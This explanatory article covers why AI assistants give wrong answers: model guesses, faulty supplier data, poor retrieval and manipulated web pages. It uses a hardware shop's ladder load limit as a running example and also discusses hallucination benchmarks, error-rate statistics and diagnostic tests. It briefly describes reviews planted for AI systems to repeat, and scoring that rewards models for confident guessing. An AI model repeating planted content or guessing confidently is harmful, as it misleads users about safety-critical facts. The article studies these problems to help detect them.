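# Hallucinations and misleading AI answers: model guesses, faulty supplied data and manipulated web content

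## How an AI answer is made and where it can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, the summaries that Google places above its search results, and the customer service assistants on company websites. Their answers are usually fluent and often correct, but some are false, and the false ones sound as confident as the rest. People commonly call these false answers hallucinations, which suggests a fault inside the model. The model may well be at fault, but the error may also come from a spreadsheet that a supplier filled in carelessly, a document that the system mistook for another, or a web page whose author hoped that an AI system would repeat it.

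Suppose a customer asks the AI assistant on a hardware shop's website how much weight a certain ladder can hold. The correct answer is 150 kg. The manufacturer tested the ladder, printed the figure on a label and put it in a product sheet. The figure has to go through several steps to get from that sheet to the customer's screen, and it can be lost or changed at each of them.

### Before the question: pretraining and post-training

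A model learns most of its general knowledge in pretraining. The developer gathers a very large collection of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, non-public material from partners and other third parties, users' conversations (subject to their privacy settings), and text written by earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, describes much the same mixture, plus physical texts the company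 acquired.

A crawler may well have picked up the ladder's product sheet, but the model does not keep the sheet as a document it can open later. Instead, training on the sheet changed a great many of the model's internal numbers by tiny amounts. Whether "150 kg" is now the most probable ending to a sentence about this ladder depends largely on how often the fact occurred in the training texts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which training texts mention repeatedly. They also show, for a simplified setting, that facts mentioned only once lead to errors after pretraining even if every training text is correct. Training texts probably mention this ladder's details far less often than a capital city.

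Real training data also contains mistakes. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, says that models absorb inaccuracies and fiction along with everything else, and that training includes no explicit mechanism for separating true from false. Developers do clean their data. Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification among its methods on its Transparency Hub, but neither method would check a ladder's stated load limit against the ladder itself.

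A pretrained model works like an autocomplete function, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also have it produce answers, score them, and adjust the model towards those that scored well. For example, the training data for Claude Opus 5 include preference data, records of which answers a judge preferred, and OpenAI reports that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the study above, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) credit post-training with removing some errors that a model picked up from its texts, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing, because it gives no points for an abstention (an answer in which the system says it does not know or declines to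 state a fact).

### When the question arrives: retrieval, context and reply

GPT-6 Astra's training data stop in early August 2026, so the model cannot have learned about a ladder that went on sale in September. Retrieval fills such gaps. When a user asks a question, the system searches a set of documents or the web and gives the results to the model.

AI systems often reword a user's question before searching the web. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries before sending it to an outside search provider. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode split a complex question into several smaller ones, search for all of them in parallel, and compose a single answer from the results, according to Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, who spoke on a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal. Each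 rewrite can lose part of what the user meant. For example, a customer who asks about "the aluminium one with the wide steps" depends on the system turning that phrase into the right product number.

The search results go into the context, which is the text the model is given when it answers. The context also includes the question and the shop's instructions for its assistant. A supplier's record and a stranger's review appear there together as text. An answer is grounded if the sources in the context support every claim in it, but it can still be wrong if those sources are wrong.

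A model can answer wrongly even when its context contains the right text. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. This happens partly because the model receives the word as a few tokens (such as D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than individual letters. A later DeepSeek model spells the word out step by step before answering and counts correctly.

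The model then writes its reply one token at a time, choosing each from several possible continuations, some more probable than others. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, explains that a setting called temperature affects this choice. A low temperature favours the most probable token, while a higher one makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. The same question can therefore receive different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

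### Contradicting the context and contradicting the world

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model itself produces. Šekrst notes that some researchers consider the word a misnomer, and adds that, as far as anyone can tell, no mental state or experience corresponds to it in a machine. The word is still in common use, and a more troublesome disagreement is over what a statement must agree with to avoid counting as a hallucination.

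*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the term's meaning has changed. In machine translation, it first referred to translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Once people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, "hallucination" came to cover factual error in general. Specialists can therefore disagree about the same reply. Suppose a user gives a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summaries may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering may call it correct.

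Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should first state which reference settles what is true, which part of it the model can access, and how to handle conflicts between sources. They then split an answer into separate claims and use the chosen reference and conflict rules to label each one true, false or unknown. The answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This definition usefully makes hidden assumptions explicit, but it is narrower than the older usage, because an invented detail that the reference neither confirms nor refutes is labelled "unknown" and so does not count as a hallucination.

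The two references that matter most in practice are the context and the world. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives the customary terms, calling a reply faithful if it keeps to its context and factual if it is correct about the world. A reply can be true but contradict the context, or false but consistent with what the model learned, as *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with two examples about the Summer Olympics. In the first, a document places the 2024 games on Mars, a user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model gives the true answer, "Paris", which contradicts the document. In the second, there is no document, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest games after the Paris games are over. It names Tokyo as the host, which is false but agrees with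 its training data.

Bang and colleagues count the first reply as a hallucination but not the second. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the context and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data, and they treat factual error alone as a separate problem. Outsiders can't easily apply this scheme because developers publish only broad descriptions of their training data. To get round this, *HalluLens* draws test questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models were trained on it. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that falsehoods in training data can cause hallucinations, but Bang and colleagues would not use the term for a model that faithfully reproduces those falsehoods.

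*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) holds that a model must follow its context even where the context conflicts with real-world facts, and that it hallucinates if it does not. This rule is sensible for a program that summarises documents but dangerous for the hardware shop, where an assistant that followed it would repeat a false load limit. Bang and colleagues are more careful, and say that whether instructions or facts take precedence should depend on the application.

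"Misleading output" is a wider term than "hallucination". It means any answer that leaves the user with a false belief, including one that faithfully repeats a false source. Many hallucinations are misleading outputs, but so are many answers that aren't hallucinations, and a better model would not by itself prevent those.

### Supplied data

Some of the text that shapes an answer is supplied data, meaning data that another party delivers for training, testing or answering, such as labelled examples, licensed databases and product feeds. In their summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic both report private datasets from third parties without naming them, and say only that they cover diverse domains. OpenAI also lists data that its vendors create.

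Supplied data can also reach a reply without the model being trained on it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, the post that launched the feature, says that answers draw on outside search engines and on content provided directly by partners. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, a help page for organisations, also lists third-party data providers that return structured information such as weather and sports results. In the shop example, the supplied data is the file in which the ladder's supplier lists dimensions, prices and load limits. A web page collected by a crawler is not supplied data in this sense, because nobody delivered it or is contractually responsible for it.

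### Four causes of one wrong answer

The shop's assistant can now go wrong in four ways. The model may guess. The data supplied to it may be wrong. The system may choose an accurate source that doesn't fit the question, or misread one that does. Or somebody may have manipulated the content, for example by planting a page for AI systems to find.

| Cause | What happens in the shop | Reply | Does the reply match the context? |
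|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses | No record of the ladder reaches the model | 120 kg | The context contains no figure |
| The supplied data are wrong | The supplier's record gives 330 kg, but the supplier meant 330 lb | 330 kg | Yes |
| The system chooses or reads a sound source badly | The system reads the record of a similar ladder, which bears 170 kg | 170 kg | The figure matches, the product does not |
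| Someone manipulated the content | A planted review gives 200 kg | 200 kg | Yes |

The supplier's number in the second row is right, since 330 lb is just under 150 kg, and only the unit is wrong. The first row is clearly a hallucination. The third is also one if the record included the other ladder's name and the model overlooked it. If the search software had removed the name, the model merely relied on the data it received. In the remaining two rows, the model reports its source correctly.

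Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, instead sort causes by the stage at which they arise, which may be data, training or inference (the running of the finished model), and warn that a fault can spread from one stage to the next. Faults can also spread among the four causes described here. If the search misses the ladder's record and the model guesses 120 kg, retrieval and guessing have both failed. Sorting by the origin of the falsehood, however, helps identify who can correct it, whether that is the model's developer, the supplier, the people who run the search, or whoever decides which pages the assistant may use.

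A reader can't see any of this in the reply. The wrong answers "This ladder bears 200 kg" and "This ladder bears 120 kg" read just like the correct one. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave specific, confident answers that were wrong. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude the name of an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A made-up acronym does little harm, and Kalai and colleagues rate such errors as less serious than hallucinations about the capacity limits of lifts. A wrong load limit for a ladder is closer to the lift example. The shop may lose a sale if the answer is 120 kg, but somebody may fall if it is 200 kg or 330 kg.

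A customer might question 330 kg, which is very high for a ladder, but 170 kg and 200 kg would seem plausible. A link to the source helps in some cases. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the cited page and check that it supports the answer. A customer who does so may notice that the page describes a different ladder, or that the figure comes from an anonymous review. The same check would not catch the error in the supplier's record, because the record does give 330 kg.

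## Measuring how often a system is wrong

Before the hardware shop looks for the cause of a wrong load limit, it should find out how often its assistant makes such mistakes. It could ask 100 questions and count the false answers, but the count depends heavily on how the shop sets up the test. Published error rates for well-known chatbots range from zero to more than half. Whoever runs a test has to choose the questions, decide whether the system may search, define an error, decide what total to divide the errors by, and choose a grader.

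### Questions and search

Systems make more errors on hard questions, so a tester can greatly change the measured error rate by changing the mix of easy and hard ones. Saturn, a British company that supplies technology to financial advice firms, put 121 questions about money to 18 models, five times each. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that accuracy averaged 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hard ones, which had several parts and involved interacting tax rules. Neither figure describes chatbots in general. The shop would learn most from questions its own customers have asked, in roughly the proportions they ask them.

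A test with search switched off measures what a model retained from training and whether its answers acknowledge gaps, while a test with search on measures the whole system, including the search software and the documents it finds. A model that scores badly without search may still work well for the shop, because the assistant is supposed to look up load limits in the supplier's record rather than recall them.

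### What counts as an error

States United, an American nonprofit, asked Google's AI and ChatGPT questions that voters might ask. According to CyberScoop, 6.9% of Google's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained verifiable factual errors in 2025, and both rates fell to zero when the group retested in three of the six original states in 2026. But States United found that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of queries about races for governor, so its error rate would be far above zero if missing candidates counted as errors.

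Saturn counted omissions as errors. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and the current models failed 57% of the time. More than half of these failures were omissions or other kinds of incompleteness. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, so the same test would have given an error rate of about 3.5% if it had counted only fabrication. Saturn has a commercial interest in the subject because its customers compete with free chatbots.

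### What to divide by

Suppose the shop tests two systems on the same 100 questions. System A answers 60 correctly and 35 incorrectly, and abstains on 5. System B answers 50 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Calculation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong share of the answers given | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 37% | 17% |
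| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 87.5% | 20% |
| Index | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 25 | 40 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, and A's is higher than B's. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions *not answered correctly*. A gave a wrong answer in 35 of 40 such cases, and B in 10 of 50.

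37% of A's answers are false, but readers can easily mistake its hallucination rate of 87.5% for that share. The rate can also mislead on its own. A system with 98 right answers, 2 wrong ones and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a useless system that always abstains has a rate of zero.

The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. B scores higher here only because the index penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. If the penalty were less than 0.4 of the reward, A would score higher. Scoring by accuracy encourages guessing because it doesn't penalize wrong answers.

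For load limits, a wrong answer surely does much more harm than a right one does good. If a wrong answer is weighted ten times as heavily as a right one, A scores −290 and B scores −50, while an assistant that always abstains scores zero. In that case, the shop should not let either system answer these questions unless it can prevent most of the errors.

### Who grades

People can grade 100 answers in an afternoon, but large tests usually rely on another AI model to compare each answer with a reference answer. This adds a second source of error. Suppose a system gets 5 of 100 answers wrong, and the grading model marks all five as wrong but also marks one in ten of the right answers as wrong. The test result will be 14 or 15 errors, about three times the true number. Mistakes in the reference answers have a similar effect. Testers should therefore have people grade a sample of the same answers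 and publish how often the grading model's grades matched theirs.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used test of models' factual knowledge and whether they decline to answer when they lack it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated program running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, discarded or revised ambiguous ones, and used the results of models from many laboratories to keep the set difficult.

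The models get no documents or search, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is wrong. Jackson and colleagues count partially correct answers among the questions not answered correctly when they calculate the hallucination rate, but these answers neither raise nor lower the index. The grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives tested did.

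At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. A program that abstained from every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The launch post, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), said that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. This is true of these deliberately hard questions but doesn't describe everyday use.

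Scores have risen a great deal since then. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed these leaders:

| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% |
| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 4% |

The new version omits questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the launch. But removing those questions lowered most models' scores, so it cannot explain the rise in the top score from 4.8 to 54.

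A different model leads on each of the three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, which imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate near 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply about 59% right answers and fewer than 5% wrong ones. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Claude Fable 5.1, which gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.

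There is little sign that models do well by memorising the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis has published. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The test is limited to English questions, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favour models of the same family.

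### Tests that supply a document

A faithfulness test compares a model's answers with a document that the tester supplies, rather than with facts about the world as AA-Omniscience does, so the model needs no prior knowledge of the subject. One such test is Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding. According to The Decoder, it has 1,719 examples in which a model must summarise, rephrase or answer questions about a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three models from different companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged whether each response adequately addressed the request and whether the document fully supported it. The first criterion stops a model from doing well with a short, evasive reply. The judges all date from 2024, and scores from that time are weak evidence of which current model is the most faithful.

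Some newer tests check faithfulness as part of grading a larger task. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. This version has 120 private legal tasks. The graders compare every piece of work with the source documents, and a model gets no credit for a task if its work contains even one material hallucination.

Rankings on the two kinds of test can differ because the tests measure different abilities. A small model may have been trained on little text about coal coke but still report the figure accurately from a document that contains it. A more knowledgeable model may add a true detail that the document lacks, which helps the user but lowers the model's score on a faithfulness test. An assistant that repeats the supplier's false "330 kg" would score perfectly on a faithfulness test.

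Different scoring rules can reverse a model's ranking even in tests that don't supply a document. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate when AA-Omniscience launched, 26%, largely by abstaining. Saturn's test counted any incomplete answer as a failure, and the same model failed 82% of the time, the worst result among the free models.

### Two studies of election answers

In autumn 2026 two organisations tested chatbots on questions about the US midterm elections of 3 November. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*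 (2026).

The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the IFPG study. It put real voter questions about candidates, policies, likely winners and voting rules to seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. The 5.1% figure covers only clear factual errors, and including misleading claims raises it to 10.9%. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions. The study therefore supports error rates from about 5% to 33%, depending on which errors, questions and products are counted.

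Forum AI's autumn figure is harder to interpret. Infobae notes that AFP gave no number of questions, no full list of the eight models and no account of the scoring. *Introducing NewsBench* describes Forum AI's method for an earlier study, from May 2026. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and had AI judges grade 12,542 responses, after adjusting the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The judges looked for any verifiable error, such as a wrong date, and the mistakes they found included a stock price off by a few dollars. The Straits Times reports that nearly 36% of election answers in that study contained an error, a rate close to the autumn figure. If Forum AI kept the same rules in autumn, its threshold for an error was probably lower than IFPG's threshold of a "clear" error.

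Answer length may matter too. Both studies counted answers with *at least one* error, and a long answer has more chances to contain one. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with three claims has a 6% chance of containing an error, and one with 25 claims has a 40% chance. A system can therefore look much worse simply because it writes more. Dividing the number of false claims by the total number of claims would remove this effect, but the grader would have to split every answer into claims.

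The results may also differ because the studies tested different systems. IFPG did not test Grok, which performed worst in Forum AI's May study, with errors in nearly 52% of its election answers. Leaving Grok out would have lowered Forum AI's May figure from 36% to about 31%, assuming each chatbot gave the same number of answers. A difference of that size can explain only a small part of a gap as large as the one in the autumn.

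Anthropic raised a different objection to the IFPG study. Dewey Square Group had sent some of its questions through an API, a connection that lets software query a model directly, and Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in those tests. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the ordinary web page and found similar results. That comparison was internal, but it was the right check to run, and anyone who tests a chatbot for the public should do the same.

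Both studies found errors that could prevent people from voting. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

### Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported on an analysis that found Google's AI Overviews accurate about nine times out of ten. According to ProPublica, the newspaper added that this error rate amounts to tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, because people search so often. Google has acknowledged that AI Overviews can make mistakes, but it told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes". That criticism alone doesn't show whether the true accuracy rate is higher or lower.

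States United's *AI and Elections* describes what appears to be the same analysis and gives much larger numbers. It reports error rates of 37% to 56%, depending on the model behind the overview, but it counts an answer as an error when the cited sources don't support it. An overview can state a true fact and link to a page that doesn't mention it. This is still a problem because readers can't confirm the fact from the link, but it doesn't necessarily give them a false belief. True but unsupported answers would explain how a system could be right 90% of the time and still fail to support a large share of its answers.

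### How much is chance

Even a well-designed test covers only a sample of the questions that people might ask. If the shop asks 100 questions and finds 5 errors, another 100 questions might turn up 2 or 9. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated so that if the shop repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

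(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed error rate, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.05 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 2% to 11%.

| Errors found | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% to 4% |
| 5 in 100 | 2% to 11% |
| 10 in 100 | 6% to 17% |
| 40 in 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 4% to 7% |

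A system that makes no errors in 100 answers could still have a true error rate of almost 4%. The intervals for 5 and 40 errors are far apart, so chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between the two election studies even if each had graded only 100 answers.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, and repeating questions breaks that assumption. Saturn collected more than 10,000 responses from only 121 different questions. Asking each question five times shows how much a model's answers vary, but little about how it would handle a new question. The interval also does not account for a biased grader or an unrepresentative set of questions, and a larger sample does not correct those faults. Systems change, so a result can go out of date within months, and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact runs its test daily.

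One hundred questions are too few for the shop to reliably tell an assistant with a 10% error rate from one with a 5% error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the shop would need to ask each assistant about 430 questions.

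## Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

The hardware shop can learn from an error rate how large its problem is, but not who can fix it. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant gave the ladder's load limit as 330 kg, when the limit on its label is 150 kg. The shop could buy a better model, rewrite the assistant's instructions or ask the supplier for new data, and it could easily pay for the wrong one. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, recommend looking for the cause before choosing a remedy. For example, retraining a model is an inefficient way to fix outdated information when a search could supply current information.

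To find the cause, the shop repeats the question, changing one condition at a time. It then checks the text that contained the error against the ladder itself.

### Save what the model received

The shop should save the exact question, the model version, the settings and instructions, the time, the search queries the system wrote, and the retrieved passages. Developers update models and web pages change, so the same question may get a different answer the next day for reasons unrelated to the complaint.

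Tracing the error requires saving the passages that reached the model, which may differ from what the search found. Software often trims search results to fit the context and can cut the part that matters. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure. In a retrieval failure, the search never finds the right document. In a generation failure, the model has the evidence and still answers wrongly. If the shop logs only the search results, a packing failure will look like a generation failure.

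In this case the model received three passages: the supplier's record listing the weight as 330 kg, a delivery page, and a customer review that doesn't mention weight.

### Ask again, several times

The shop first sends the saved question and passages to the model ten times. Varying answers suggest that the model is guessing. If the answers agree, they probably come from the passages or from something the model learned in training. Here all ten answers give 330 kg.

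Next, the shop asks the question ten times without any passages. It also removes any instruction to answer only from documents, because that would make the model abstain. The model answers 120 kg four times, 150 kg three times and 100 kg three times. It seems to have no firm figure for this ladder, and it never answers 330 kg, so the error probably came from the passages. If the model had also answered 330 kg without them, the shop would suspect the training data, although the passages could still have contributed.

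If the model makes a mistake in one answer out of ten, ten repeats still have a 35% chance of missing it. So the shop can't conclude that the customer misread the screen just because the error doesn't come back.

It also helps to vary the wording. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions without documents, then rephrased the questions the models got wrong. For 62% of these questions, at least one rewording or change of settings produced the right answer. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can access the knowledge, and advise trying about ten paraphrases before giving a model extra documents. This test is weak for the ladder, however, because load limits tend to be round numbers and the model may have reached 150 kg three times by luck.

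### Semantic entropy

A person can see at a glance whether ten answers agree, but a system that handles thousands of questions needs a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that depends on the meaning of the answers and ignores their wording. Their method samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread across them. In its simpler version the formula is

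H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k and ln is the natural logarithm. The ten answers without passages fell into groups of four, three and three, so

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09

The ten answers with the saved passages form one group, so

H = −(1 × ln 1) = 0

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum for a sample of this size, about 2.30.

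The measure detects unstable guesses because a model without a firm figure assigns similar probabilities to several figures, and random sampling then picks different ones. But if the training texts repeatedly gave the same wrong load limit, that figure may be by far the most probable, and every sample will repeat it. A false record in the context can have the same effect. The entropy is then zero, as it is when all ten answers are right. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not suit consistent errors learned from training data.

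Researchers usually score such a detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the original study, which mostly used open models from 2023. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that varied between samples from errors that were the same in every sample. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the constant ones. In the model families tested, larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones, or slightly more.

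The more recent *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) also reports discouraging results, with scores of only 0.48 to 0.62 on GPT-5.4. For 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into a single group. This may be partly due to the grouping method, which compared the overall similarity of answers. Such software can rate two answers as nearly identical when they differ by one digit.

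Grouping can also separate answers that should count as the same. The software that Farquhar and colleagues used treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date, although the difference probably didn't matter. For load limits, the shop should convert all units before comparing the numbers, so that "150 kg" and "330 lb" are grouped together.

The temperature setting also matters, because at a very low temperature the answers hardly vary and a guess can look like knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and took a separate answer at 0.1 as the model's best attempt. They did not find their method particularly sensitive to sampling details, but if the shop's assistant normally uses a very low temperature, the shop should run the repeats at a higher one.

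An ambiguous question can produce high entropy even when the model isn't guessing. Pawar and colleagues give the example of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, which may be 6, 7, 12 or 15 depending on the jurisdiction. Entropy can also be low because the model declined to answer every time, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes. Somebody should therefore read the answers as well as the score.

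A second model can help catch errors that the first makes every time. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B always got wrong in the same way. The shop should ask the second model without the saved passages, since a false record could mislead both. If the models disagree, the shop has a reason to check the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may have learned from the same faulty pages.

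### Change what the model reads

The shop now replaces the saved passages with the manufacturer's product sheet, which it has verified. The model answers 150 kg ten times, so it can read the figure correctly. If it had still been wrong, the fault would have been in its reading or reasoning. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing such systems that applies a similar rule. The tool attributes an error to the model's failure to extract the answer only if the context contained all the necessary evidence.

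This test can't show that the search would have found the sheet, or that the model would have relied on it among other documents. So the shop adds the sheet to the three saved passages and asks again. Suppose the model now answers 330 kg six times and 150 kg four times. Adding a good source would not be enough, so the shop would have to correct or remove the bad one.

To find out which passage is bad, the shop takes the product sheet away and removes the saved passages one at a time. The answer remains 330 kg without the delivery page and without the review. The answers vary again without the supplier's record, which suggests that the record is the bad passage.

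Real cases are often less clear. If two passages both gave 330 kg, removing either one might change nothing. The model may also know the figure from training and not need the passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removing single passages identifies where a claim came from. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Removing a passage measures how much it supports a claim, but not whether the claim came from it.

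A more direct test is to edit a copy of the record so that it gives an unusual figure found nowhere else, such as 337 kg. If the answer changes to 337 kg, the model is taking its figure from the edited record. It may not have used the original record in the same way, because an unusual figure may be more or less likely to influence the answer.

Some assistants search several times before answering, using earlier results to decide what to look for next, so removing an early passage can change every later search. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) warns that reading the log cannot show that a suspicious step caused the final answer. The shop has to change that step, let the assistant continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

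### Check the passage against the ladder

None of these tests can show whether the record is false. To find out, someone has to check the label, which gives the limit as 150 kg (330 lb). The supplier's record has the right number with the wrong unit. Other shops' websites are less reliable than the label because those shops may have received the same faulty record.

The shop should also find out who published the passage and when. A unit error in a supplier's record suggests an ordinary mistake, which a check at delivery could have caught. An anonymous review that exaggerates the limit may be part of an attempt to manipulate the assistant, especially if similar claims appeared on several new pages at about the same time. But an honest reviewer who misread the label could have written the same sentence. A page that went online after the assistant answered cannot have caused the error. An old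 page may have been accurate for an earlier version of the ladder.

### Search the training data

If a model gives the same wrong figure without being given any passages, the next place to look is its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

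OLMoTrace looks for stretches of a reply that occur word for word in those documents. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow, so the program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. For each starting point in the reply, it finds the longest matching stretch. It then keeps the longer and more unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a reply of typical length. A user who doubts a statement about Seattle's Space Needle, for example, can open a document that contains the same words and often follow a link to the original web page.

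A word-for-word search requires the documents themselves, so the shop can't run one on a model whose training data are secret. The model's developers could run one on their own data.

A matching document is also only a lead. Liu and colleagues caution OLMoTrace users against treating it as the cause of the reply or as evidence for it. The phrase "330 kg", for example, surely occurs in many documents about other things. The tool can also miss the true source if the model has reworded it. In a test on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that changing the names in a program broke up the long matches OLMoTrace relies on, and the original no longer ranked first.

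### Results and likely causes

The complaint about 330 kg ends with the supplier. The same tests would give different results for the other wrong answers that the assistant might give about this ladder:

| Wrong answer | Repeated with the saved passages | Repeated without passages | With the correct sheet alone | What the comparison finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
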